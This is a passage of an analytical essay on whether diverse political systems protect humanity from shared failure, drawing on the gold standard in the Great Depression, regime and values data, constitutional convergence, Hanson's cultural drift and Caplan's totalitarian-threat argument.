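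The first assumption matters most for the insurance claim. If equality does not reduce invention, every country could adopt Scandinavian institutions without harming the others, and the variety would have no special value. If it does, the variety is useful, but it is variety within one political model, since the United States and Sweden are both capitalist democracies. The followers would also be less independent than they look, because a collapse in the leading country would slow their growth too. In the model, one of them would then have a reason to raise its own rewards and take over the lead, though a country whose politics rules out such rewards could not.

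## One monetary rule for many countries: the gold standard in the Great Depression

In the 1920s most of the world's market economies adopted the gold standard, under which a government promises to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991) lists China, Spain, Portugal, Romania and Japan as the only sizable market economies outside it by the end of 1928, and the last three soon joined. Members included parliamentary democracies such as Britain and France, Fascist Italy and authoritarian Poland. When the Great Depression began in 1929, this shared rule spread it from country to country.

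### Why countries joined

If two currencies each have a fixed price in gold, the exchange rate between them hardly moves, so a merchant who sells abroad on credit knows what the payment will be worth. *Exchange-Rate Regimes and International Trade* (López-Córdova and Meissner, 2000) studied more than 1,100 pairs of countries between 1870 and 1910. Two countries on gold traded 60% more with each other than with countries on a different standard. Countries that already traded heavily had the most reason to adopt the same standard, so the gold standard may explain only part of this difference. *The Rise and Fall of World Trade, 1870–1939* (Estevadeordal, Frantz and Taylor, 2002) still names the gold standard and cheaper transport as the two main causes of the growth of trade before 1913.

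Members could also borrow more cheaply, because lenders took membership as a sign that a government would not print money to escape its debts. Obstfeld and Taylor (2002), in *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard*, estimate that before 1914 membership lowered the interest rate a country paid in London by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. A government that owed £50 million would have saved £200,000 to £300,000 a year.

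The evidence on whether returning to gold lowered a country's borrowing costs in the 1920s is mixed. Obstfeld and Taylor found that returning to the old gold price was no longer enough to get a country cheaper loans in London. But Bordo and Edelstein, in *Was Adherence to the Gold Standard a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval"?*, found that American lenders still charged returning countries substantially less. Governments also wanted the respectability of a gold currency, especially after the inflation that followed the First World War. The old gold standard had run for more than thirty years without a major crisis, so they had good reason to trust it.

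### How the gold standard spread the Depression

Suppose a central bank owns gold worth 40 million and has issued 100 million in notes, and the law requires it to hold gold worth at least 40% of its notes. Foreigners then exchange 4 million in notes for gold and take it home. The remaining 36 million in gold can support only 90 million in notes, so the bank has to take another 6 million out of circulation. In total, the money supply falls by 10 million, two and a half times the value of the gold lost.

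The central bank does this mainly by raising its interest rate. Higher rates attract foreign money, but they also discourage people at home from borrowing and spending. Shops and factories cut their prices to sell their goods. Wages usually fall more slowly than prices, so employers lose money and lay off workers.

Falling prices also make debts harder to repay. In countries on gold, wholesale prices fell by about 13% in 1930 and again in 1931. After both falls, a farmer had to sell about 30% more grain to repay a fixed debt. When enough borrowers cannot pay, depositors fear for their savings and rush to withdraw them. A central bank would normally lend to sound banks during a run, but under the gold standard it could not create many new notes without more gold. It often raised interest rates instead, to protect its gold reserves.

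When one country raised its interest rate, it drew gold from others, which then had to raise their own rates. A country in difficulty also bought less from its neighbours. In theory, the countries that gained gold should have issued more money and let their prices rise, which would have eased the pressure on the rest. But nothing forced them to, whereas a country that kept losing gold would eventually run out.

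France and the United States held close to 60% of the world's monetary gold, and both let their prices fall in 1929. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had raised interest rates mainly to slow speculation in shares. Among the 24 countries that Bernanke and James studied, France's share of the gold rose from about 15% in 1928 to 32% in 1932, partly because French law barred the central bank from buying government bonds, the usual way of turning gold into more money.

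The bank panics peaked in 1931. The Creditanstalt, a bank that owned 64 companies and about 65% of Austria's nominal capital, failed in May. By the end of the summer, depositors had run on banks in Germany, Hungary, Poland, Latvia and Romania, and on branches of German banks in Turkey and Egypt.

Some countries on gold avoided this stage because their banks were organized differently. Canada's banks had branches across the country, and none failed. Sweden, Japan and the Netherlands had reorganized or closed weak banks in the 1920s and had only isolated failures in the 1930s. In the United States, which had thousands of small local banks, 1,860 banks failed between August 1931 and January 1932.

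### Leaving early and leaving late

Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries, some of which had left gold early and others late or not at all. By 1935, industry had recovered further in countries whose currencies had lost more of their 1929 gold value. On the line that best fits their data, industrial output in 1935 is about 85% of its 1929 level for a country whose currency had kept its full gold value, like the French franc, and about 113% for one whose currency had lost 41%, like the British pound.

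Bernanke and James found the same pattern in their larger sample. The table gives the approximate average percentage change in each year. Countries switch groups when they leave gold.

| Year | Wholesale prices, on gold | Wholesale prices, off gold | Industrial output, on gold | Industrial output, off gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | −13 | −1 | −18 | −6 |
| 1933 | −7 | 0 | +9 | +8 |
| 1934 | −4 | +3 | +3 | +12 |
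| 1935 | −5 | +4 | +1 | +9 |

Output grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off gold than in those on it. The interest saved by staying on gold was tiny in comparison, since half a percentage point on a public debt equal to a year's national income is 0.5% of that income a year. The gain in trade is harder to compare with the lost output, but it did not last through the crisis. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that countries that stayed on gold resorted more to tariffs, import quotas and currency controls than those that left.

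Eichengreen and Sachs reject the idea that countries that were recovering anyway found it easier to leave the gold standard, because devaluation came before recovery in every case and the decision to leave depended largely on events of the 1920s. Countries that had suffered high inflation in that decade were the most determined to keep their gold price. Eichengreen and Sachs also found that countries that devalued gained gold, and that some of their recovery came at their neighbours' expense. If all countries had devalued together and issued more money, all of them would probably have benefited.

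### Why leaving took so long

No treaty kept a country on gold, and a government could suspend its promise overnight. Australia did so in December 1929. Britain followed in September 1931, when it was running out of reserves, and Denmark, Norway and Sweden left the same month. Of the 24 countries Bernanke and James studied, 14 gave up the full gold standard in 1931, some by devaluing and others, such as Germany, by restricting purchases of foreign currency.

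Many of the countries that followed Britain off gold did so by choice, not in a panic. Britain's recovery had barely begun, so they could not yet have seen good results. But Britain's departure showed that a respectable country could leave, and it gave countries that sold a lot to Britain a practical reason to keep their currencies in step with the pound.

By 1933 the evidence for leaving gold was much better, yet France and the Netherlands stayed on it until October 1936. The franc had collapsed repeatedly between 1922 and 1926, and in Eichengreen and Sachs's account neither the French public nor officials would consider devaluation. They had drawn a reasonable lesson from an inflationary crisis, that the currency must be defended, and applied it to a deflationary one.

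Countries that left the gold standard one at a time also made it harder for the others to stay. After each departure, investors looked for the next currency likely to fall, and central banks exchanged their pounds and dollars for gold, which made gold scarcer. *Relaxing the External Constraint*, a study of Europe in the 1930s, concludes that without international cooperation, devaluation was necessary for recovery, but that it also made exchange rates less predictable.

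### Spain and China outside the system

Spain never returned to gold, and its currency, the peseta, floated. Choudhri and Kochin (1980), in *The Exchange Rate and the International Transmission of Business Cycle Disturbances*, compared eight small European countries. Output and prices fell severely in the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Poland, which stayed on gold, but were fairly stable in Spain.

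Later work makes Spain's escape look much less complete. By Bernanke and James's figures, Spanish industrial output fell by about 16% between 1929 and 1933, a smaller fall than in Belgium (28%) or Poland (32%) but a larger one than in the Netherlands (10%). Jorge-Sotelo (2018), in *The limits to lender of last resort interventions in emerging economies*, puts Spain's loss of national output between 1931 and 1934 at 13% relative to its earlier trend. Depositors panicked in April 1931, when local elections unexpectedly brought down the monarchy. The central bank could not lend freely to stop the run, because the peseta had already fallen sharply and Spanish banks owed money in foreign currencies.

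Spain's leaders also held much the same beliefs about money as leaders of the countries on gold. Several finance ministers resigned over the falling peseta, and by mid-1932 the government had tied it to the French franc, which brought France's falling prices to Spain. Nodari (2023) describes a similar case in Mexico, where officials preferred a fixed exchange rate until the crisis of 1931 forced them to give it up. Because Spain shared its neighbours' beliefs about money, it used little of the freedom that its different monetary rule gave it.

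China's money was silver and notes that banks exchanged for silver. The world price of silver fell between 1929 and 1931, so China's currency lost value abroad without any decision by its government. *Silver fetters* (Ho and Lai 2013) shows that Chinese prices rose in those years while prices in gold-standard countries fell. *A silver lifeboat, not silver fetters* (Ho and Lai 2016) simulates the economy and finds that silver explains why China suffered less than other major countries in the first two years of the Depression.

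This protection began to fail when Britain and others left gold, because silver became more expensive in their currencies and Chinese prices fell. In June 1934 the US Congress ordered the Treasury to buy large amounts of silver at above-market prices, largely to please the silver-mining states. Silver poured out of China, and the Chinese government taxed silver exports that October. In November 1935 it replaced silver with paper money that people could not exchange for metal.

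Economists disagree about how much the American silver purchases harmed China. Milton Friedman argues in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Silver, and China* (1992) that they imposed severe deflation on the country, forced it off silver and made its later hyperinflation worse. But Brandt and Sargent point out in *Interpreting New Evidence about China and U.S. Silver Purchases* (1989) that Chinese bank notes and deposits grew faster than silver coin disappeared, industry expanded, and there was no general bank panic. They think the government abandoned silver because it wanted to profit from the metal's higher price and have more freedom to finance its spending. In *The Chinese Silver Standard* (2024), Li and Nason also doubt that the American law was decisive. In their monthly data, the silver system was least stable in the early 1920s and the Great Depression, and its behaviour hardly changed in the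 months around the law's passage.

On either account, foreign markets and foreign governments largely determined China's price level. China escaped the first two years of the Depression because silver happened to fall in value as gold rose, and its tie to silver hurt it when silver rose. A different monetary system can be a good hedge even if it is no better than the others, but the hedge may stop working when other countries change their systems.

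### Monetary rules and political models

A country's form of government does not explain when it left gold. Britain, a democracy, and Japan, an empire in which the army was gaining power, left within three months of each other, while democratic France and authoritarian Poland both stayed until 1936. These are only a few cases, and others might show some effect of politics. Still, countries with different political models can share a disastrous policy, which in the formula for shared failure is a flaw common to all the models.

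The number of independent states mattered more, because each government could leave the gold standard without anyone's permission, and those that did gave the others an example. A world government on gold would have had no neighbour whose recovery could show that the policy was wrong. But it could have devalued everywhere at once, which Eichengreen and Sachs think would have worked best.

The Soviet Union is the one case in which a different political model clearly mattered. The state owned industry, controlled foreign trade and directed investment by plan, so a bank panic in Vienna could not close a Soviet factory. Soviet industrial output grew rapidly between 1928 and 1932 while output collapsed in the United States and Germany, and many Western visitors concluded that planning had solved unemployment. But the Depression still reached the Soviet Union through trade. The world price of grain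 fell, so the government had to export more grain to buy the same foreign machines. It kept exporting during the famine of 1932–33 and refused outside help.

The Soviet and capitalist economies therefore failed for largely separate reasons, as the insurance claim requires, but at almost the same time. Foreign admirers also saw the new factories more easily than the starving villages, so the Soviet example could have led other countries to copy the system at its worst moment.

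### The euro and bank capital rules

Countries that adopted the euro, the common European currency launched in 1999, gave up the power to devalue altogether. *The Tale of Two Great Crises* (Fratianni and Giri, 2015) compared monetary policy, exchange rates and banks in the Depression and the financial crisis of 2008, and found more similarities than differences. When foreign lenders lost confidence in Greece, its government cut spending and wages as countries on gold had done. Greek output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27%. Iceland had its own currency, which lost about half its value against the euro, and its unemployment stayed below 10%. Leaving the euro was harder than leaving gold had been in 1931, since Greece would have had to create a new currency while it still owed its debts in euros.

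However, the euro area had a central bank that could create money without gold. It lent heavily to banks in the countries that were losing deposits, and its promise in July 2012 to do whatever was needed to save the euro lowered borrowing costs for governments in difficulty. Ireland, Spain and Portugal recovered without leaving the euro. Greece had also borrowed far too much before the crisis, and a separate currency would not have cancelled those debts.

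Bank regulators had converged too. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, which more than a hundred countries eventually adopted in some form, a bank had to fund a $100 business loan with at least $8 of its own capital. A home mortgage needed only $4, and from 2001 American regulators required only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy the same assets, and banks that hold the same assets can fail together. When American house prices fell, the mortgage securities held by American and European banks lost value at the same time.

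But common rules cannot explain the whole crisis. Many of the worst loans came from American mortgage companies that the accord did not cover. Without the accord, banks might have held even less capital, since governments would have been tempted to attract business with looser rules. Canada applied the same accord, and no Canadian bank failed in 2008, but its regulator asked for more capital than the minimum and limited each bank's total assets relative to its capital.

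## How different today's political systems are, and why they grow alike

Countries with very different governments adopted the gold standard and later the Basel rules, so a count of political models may overstate how independently societies would fail. It is also unclear whether the number of models is rising or falling, because studies of regime types, people's values and constitutions have produced conflicting results.

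### Types of regime

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden publishes one of the most detailed counts of regimes. Thousands of scholars and other experts score countries on hundreds of features, such as whether courts can restrain the government, and V-Dem uses the scores to sort the countries into four types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures.

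| Type of regime | Main feature | Countries, 1975 | Countries, 2025 | Share of people, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the national leadership | 82 | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free and fair | 40 | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, with freedom of speech and association | 16 | 56 | 19% |
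| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the government | 20 | 31 | 7% |

Democracy spread for decades and is now retreating. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, when the United States dropped to the category of electoral democracy. Closed autocracies increased from 22 to 35 in six years. V-Dem finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. Because 21 countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

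Democracy can retreat without reducing political variety. The chance that two randomly chosen countries have the same type of regime fell from about 36% in 1975 to about 27% now, close to the 25% minimum for four types. The chance that two randomly chosen people live under the same type fell less, from 36% to 33%, because so many people live in electoral autocracies. If the present trend continued long enough, variety would shrink again as autocracies came to cover most of the world.

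These types show how democratic a country is, which is only part of its political model. China, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan are all closed autocracies, but communist parties rule China and Cuba, a royal family rules Saudi Arabia, and a clerical movement, the Taliban, rules Afghanistan. These governments justify their power with different ideas and would probably make different mistakes. V-Dem's count leaves out much of this variety among autocracies. It can also exaggerate the variety among democracies, since slightly weaker courts are enough to put a country in a different category from its neighbour.

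### Values

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national values are converging, as they should be if modern life were making everyone think alike. They used the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions in the World Values Survey, which has asked the same questions in many countries since 1981. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the national averages were spread.

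The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and more than doubled for the acceptance of homosexuality. Between the first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest, while average answers on these questions hardly changed in Asia and Africa.

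However, the divergence has slowed. Jackson and Medvedev found that values in the 33 countries with data for every decade became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. The statistical link between how close two countries are and how similar their values are rose from 0.16 in the first round of surveys to 0.35 in the latest. The world may be heading for a few regional cultures that differ sharply from one another, which would be less variety than one would expect from the number of countries.

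The 40 questions leave out much that people care about, and the samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples. Cultures can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey that asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how acceptable they found 150 everyday behaviours. Societies still differ, but people have generally become more tolerant of these behaviours.

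### Constitutions

Law and Versteeg (2011), in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, compared 729 constitutions that 188 countries used between 1946 and 2006, checking each for 60 provisions, 56 of them rights. The average constitution contained 19 of these rights in 1946 and 33 in 2006. By then, 97% of constitutions included freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality. The share of countries whose constitutions explicitly let courts strike down laws rose from 25% to 82%.

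Yet the average similarity between two constitutions fell slightly, from 0.377 to 0.352, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance would produce. The measure partly explains this, because it gives little credit for agreement that is likely by chance. If two constitutions each contain 54 of the 60 provisions and each omit a different six, they agree on 48 provisions but score about −0.11. Two constitutions that each contain 20 provisions and share 10 of them agree on only 40, including the 30 that both omit, but they score 0.25.

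Law and Versteeg also found that constitutions have been moving toward two types. One type, found mostly in countries with a British legal tradition, mainly protects people from the state, through rules against arbitrary arrest and unfair trials. The other gives the state broad duties, such as providing education, health care and work. More than 40% of constitutions fell between the two types in 1946, but only about 20% did in 2006. Constitutions close to the same type have also grown more alike.

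Eubank (2019), in *The Evolution of National Constitutions*, found that the forms of government set out in national constitutions converged over the twentieth century towards dispersed power and long lists of explicit rights.

A constitution's text can be a poor guide to how a country works. The constitutions of North Korea and Luxembourg both guarantee private property, free vocational training and rest for workers. Law and Versteeg accept that some constitutions neither limit nor describe what the state does. Their study is therefore better evidence about how governments justify themselves than about how they govern.

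### Whether these countries would fail separately

Differences between regimes protect humanity most when the danger comes from how a government uses power or learns about problems. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported false harvest figures and nobody could publicly contradict them. Similar limits on speech are now spreading. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression deteriorated substantially in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. The 44 countries have several types of regime, so governments with quite different constitutions could all be slow to learn of the same disaster.

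Other dangers reach countries through what they buy and use. During the Cold War the two blocs had largely separate industries, currencies and computers. Today factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, the US dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades, and fossil fuels still supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy. A war or an earthquake that stopped Taiwan's factories would harm industry in China, Germany and Saudi Arabia, whatever their forms of government. In the formula, such an event is mostly a common shock. Countries would have protection only if they responded differently, for example because some had their own chip factories or could manage with older chips.

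Political rivalry can still produce that kind of difference. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. China largely escaped because few organizations there used CrowdStrike. The Chinese government had long encouraged them to buy domestic software, mainly out of distrust of the United States. Democracies could have had the same protection by choosing a wider range of suppliers, but most had no strong reason to.

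Societies may also come to depend on the same AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that if societies all hand decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, identical mistakes could replace the varied ones people make. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in late 2025. That figure leaves out much other use of AI, and Chinese companies also make capable models. But having a choice of suppliers gives less protection if their models have the same flaws.

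### Why states grow alike

Stronger powers have often imposed institutions on weaker ones. Law and Versteeg describe how many British colonies in Africa and the Caribbean became independent with bills of rights that British officials had modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights. American influence is also clear in the constitutions of Japan, Liberia and the Philippines. MIT Media Lab's *What countries' constitutions reveal about how societies evolve* describes research that found traces of colonial history in some provisions, while others followed the dominant ideas of their time. Pressure can also be legal or financial. The European Union requires countries that want to join to adopt its whole body of law, and lenders such as the International Monetary Fund attach conditions to their loans.

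Governments also copy states they respect, often before they know whether the copied institution will work for them. The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues made this the centre of their world society theory. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997) they imagined explorers finding an unknown society on an island, and predicted that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a census, schools and a seat at the United Nations. Although it had managed without these things, it would adopt them because the rest of the world expects a proper country to have them.

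The theory explains why countries with little in common in wealth or trade have similar official institutions. Law and Versteeg mention Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state and which has followed international constitutional norms partly to strengthen its legitimacy. Governments also have more than one model to follow. Legal History Blog's *Ramdas et al. on the Diffusion of Constitutions* (2025) describes a study that traced the influence of 16 well-known constitutions on 572 newer ones between 1900 and 2020. The American constitution has lost influence, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Global influence of U.S. Constitution on the decline, study reveals*, while the set of rights that nearly all constitutions share has grown.

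Meyer and his colleagues expected a gap between such official forms and daily practice, and the North Korean constitution is an extreme case. Where the gap is wide, copying the forms removes less real variety than it seems to. But autocrats seem to copy one another's practices too. Of the 44 governments that V-Dem finds becoming more autocratic, 32 have increased media censorship.

Competition puts harsher pressure on states to become alike. The international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because no higher authority protects states, those that ignore a rival's successful methods put themselves in danger. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other continental powers and Japan copied its system of military staff officers. Failing to copy it would have been reckless, even for states that disliked Prussia's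 politics.

Waltz's argument works better for armies than for political models. The United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely for four decades and built similar nuclear arsenals, but they kept opposite economic systems and forms of government. Competition forces states to copy only what they need to survive. But if one political model were much better at producing wealth or weapons, it could push out the others, even if people lived better under one of them.

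### A future that nobody chose

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, takes this reasoning much further. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease, but over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, because groups that kept hunting and gathering lost their land to farmers.

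Assadi sees several ways to stop such a process. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse, or states could agree to ban them and keep the agreement. A strong advantage for defenders would also work, because a society that nobody could conquer could ignore its rivals. Without any of these, it is hard to see how people could choose their future. As an illustration, if world government, lasting agreement and a strong defensive advantage each had a 30% chance of arising when the ones before it had failed, the chance of having none of them would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

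The world can therefore have many independent states but few political models. If attackers usually win, rivalry can remove every model except the most competitive one, without anyone having decided that it was the best. Independent states are most free to remain different when defenders have the advantage.

Assadi admits that competition seems weak today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks costs them money and harms their health without giving them any advantage. They can make such choices because they are far richer than survival requires, and because technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to remove inferior institutions. Assadi thinks both conditions could end, for instance if technical progress stopped and populations grew until most people were poor again.

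### Hanson's cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson worries about what happens while competition is weak. He thinks humans succeeded because they copy one another's behaviour and because groups with bad habits used to lose out to groups with better ones. This process needs enough variety, and enough pressure to remove failures, to keep up with how quickly circumstances and habits change. Hanson compares it to driving on a winding road, which is manageable at a moderate speed, but a driver who goes too fast or reacts too slowly will leave the road.

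Three hundred years ago, he argues, the balance was good. There were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed reluctantly. War, famine and disease often struck them, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that had adopted harmful habits. Since then states have merged these cultures into a few hundred national ones, and educated elites around the world have formed, in his view, a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so circumstances change fast. People also admire activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with whether the new customs help a society last. Because of peace, wealth and medicine, cultures now hardly ever die.

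A calculation shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose a culture has a 10% chance in any century of adopting a norm that will slowly ruin it. If there are thousands of cultures, about a tenth adopt such a norm each century and others take their place. If there is only one, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of adopting such a norm within ten centuries, and no other culture can replace it.

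Hanson limits the argument to culture, by which he means norms that are hard for one person to change alone. Businesses can try new products and methods on their own, and they innovate faster than ever. But someone who wants to marry at twenty and have six children will find that schools, jobs, housing and friendships are all organized around a different kind of life. He thinks culture may have been drifting for a long time. Some of the drift would be random, and some would be a return to the habits of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, such as more leisure and travel and less religion, war and self-discipline, now that the pressure to behave like farmers has gone.

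His main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women have about 2.25 children on average, one fewer than in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the average is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady without migration. He also suspects that drift is behind rising mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and heavy spending on education and medicine, but considers these cases less clear.

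He forecasts that the world's population and economy will peak and then decline, and that innovation will stop. Meanwhile, small, inward-looking religious groups with many children, such as the Amish in North America and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would keep doubling every twenty years and dominate the world within a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians in the Roman Empire. He expects that these groups would then become rich and peaceful, form a new worldwide culture and start to drift too.

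Hanson has no attractive remedy. He writes that splitting the world into many small and very different groups would help, but it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore the old pressures, but it would obviously do terrible harm.

### Testing the drift argument

The survey data do not support the idea that ordinary people share a single world culture. Jackson and Medvedev found national values moving apart, and no general trend in disagreement within countries. Hanson could reply that he means elites, who are too few to affect a national average much. Elites write constitutions, so the growing list of rights that nearly all constitutions share gives him some support. So does the worldwide shift towards permissive everyday norms, because his argument depends more on societies changing in the same direction than on how far apart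 they remain. He may be about right that there are a few regional cultures and one world elite, but "monoculture" is too strong a word for that.

Fertility does not fit the theory as well as it seems to. Hong Kong and Canada were about equally rich between 2000 and 2020. By 2020, Canadians rated homosexuality at 0.74 on a scale of how justifiable it is, while people in Hong Kong rated it at 0.44. Yet Hong Kong has had much lower fertility, with fewer than one child per woman in recent years. Countries do not seem to need a liberal Western view of personal freedom to have fewer children. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement in communist China, the Islamic Republic of Iran and democratic Italy.

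Many economists, following Gary Becker, explain the fall in birth rates by changed circumstances. More children survive, educating them costs more, and women who can earn good wages give up more income to raise them. If that is the main cause, people in different cultures are responding sensibly to similar conditions, and we need not suppose that they adopted a harmful norm from a world elite. But this explanation would weaken the insurance claim just as much, because societies with very different political systems would all have responded to the same change in the same way, and having several systems would have provided no protection.

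Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, give some reason to expect that societies can adapt when their inherited habits don't suit present conditions. In their theory, such a mismatch leads parents to pass on better-suited traits, people to borrow from other groups, and groups with useful traits to grow faster. Differences among ethnic groups' folklore and music are consistent with the theory. But these differences developed over a very long time in a world of many separate groups, which Hanson thinks no longer exists.

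The arithmetic behind his forecast is sound. About 400,000 Amish doubling every twenty years would number some 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. The weak point is the assumption that their growth will continue. The birth rate of Haredi women in Israel has fallen since the early 2000s, from over seven children each to between six and seven. Utah, where most people once belonged to large Mormon families, now has a birth rate below replacement. Groups that keep their distance from modern life may find that harder as they grow, because they need more jobs outside their communities and because 400 million people could not rely on others to run their hospitals and defend their borders.

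People can also reject Hanson's standard for judging a culture. He argues that those who want to achieve anything through their descendants should want their culture to last, because cultures that fail to reproduce disappear. That is true, but a culture can last for centuries while making its members miserable. Farming spread for the reasons Hanson admires, but in Assadi's account it left early farmers hungrier and sicker. The pressures that removed bad habits from peasant cultures worked by killing people, and they would have removed gentle cultures that could not defend themselves along with harmful ones.

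Falling fertility is also a slow danger. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be a little under three quarters the size of the one before. A population of ten billion would still number about 350 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, so governments and families would have a long time to try something different. But a smaller population would probably produce fewer inventions, and people used to small families might find it hard to change.

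If Hanson's forecast is right, variety would still save humanity from extinction, because a few groups that refused to join the majority culture would outlast it. But these groups might not preserve much of the knowledge or many of the institutions that most people today would want to save. The Amish, who could be among the survivors, usually end formal schooling at about fourteen and rely on outsiders for hospitals and much of their manufacturing.

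## Errors that no outside rival can correct

Hanson forecasts that a few religious groups will outlast everyone else because nobody forces them to join the majority, but a world government could force them. Several writers fear that a single global power could make a mistake permanent.

A singleton need not be cruel, and it could change its policies as governments do now. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton, for example if a few similar dictatorships divided the world among themselves. People disagree about how easily a singleton would lead to lock-in and whether anything besides rivals could prevent it.

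### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He writes about governments that tried to remake human nature, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. The main ones did not last long, and he asks whether that was inherent in them or a matter of luck. He admits that there are few cases, and that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so connected that they count as roughly one.

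Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled until he died if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their regimes changed under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and freed most of the slave labourers, and his criticism of Stalin demoralized the party. By 1985 the Soviet leadership could hardly find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, so it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of hand. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death and in effect returned farming to private hands.

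Caplan points out that these systems were most secure when they performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Conditions were comparatively good when change began, so worsening performance doesn't explain the reforms. He thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen those countries for themselves.

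A regime can isolate itself to protect its future leaders from comparisons with other countries, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and may eventually fall so far behind that other countries could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Stagnation might even help it survive, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous changes. Caplan adds that future rulers might screen officials' brains or genes for signs of doubt, or use medicine to keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance of the public would matter less, because the real threat came from sceptics inside the party.

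### Regimes with freer neighbours

The later reforms fit Caplan's account well. Deng toured Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, just before his reforms began, and Gorbachev had visited several Western countries before he took power. (Singapore was hardly a liberal democracy, so its wealth may have impressed Deng more than any freedom did.)

The earlier change is harder to credit to foreign examples. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, the new leaders released more than a million prisoners. They had feared arrest themselves, which gave them a reason to end the terror whatever was happening abroad. Caplan suggested another internal cause in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, on the blog Econlib. The most ruthless people win a dictatorship's first power struggles and get rid of their closest competitors. If that leaves milder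 people to inherit, a world regime might also become less murderous after its founders died, though it might not give up power.

Conquest also ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, where about a quarter of the population died in three years. Vietnam, another communist one-party state, drove them out in 1979. Cambodians needed an independent neighbour with an army, but it did not need to have a different political model.

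Caplan describes North Korea and communist Albania as "hermit kingdoms", and predicts that freer neighbours would overwhelm such states in the long run. Albania's regime fell between 1990 and 1992, soon after the other communist governments of Eastern Europe. North Korea's has lasted 78 years, longer than the Communist Party ruled Russia. It has survived beside South Korea, a democracy whose income per person is nearly thirty times as high by South Korean estimates. The Kim family has twice passed power from father to son, and an heir has more to lose from reform than a party official does. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, so no country could now invade it without considerable risk.

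Outsiders have also helped keep the North Korean regime in power. China provides most of its trade, and foreign governments sent food during the famine of the 1990s. The country is therefore a poor model of a world regime, which would have no patron to rescue it. But it shows that a totalitarian government can survive for generations next to a freer and much richer one.

Foreign comparisons put even less pressure on ordinary dictatorships. Caplan notes that many of them keep their citizens reasonably prosperous, so they can allow foreign travel and trade without much danger. Most of today's autocracies are of this kind, so a free neighbour may do little to correct them.

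### The number of countries

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He offered this personal judgment to make the disagreement clearer.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| What he knew when he wrote | 5% |
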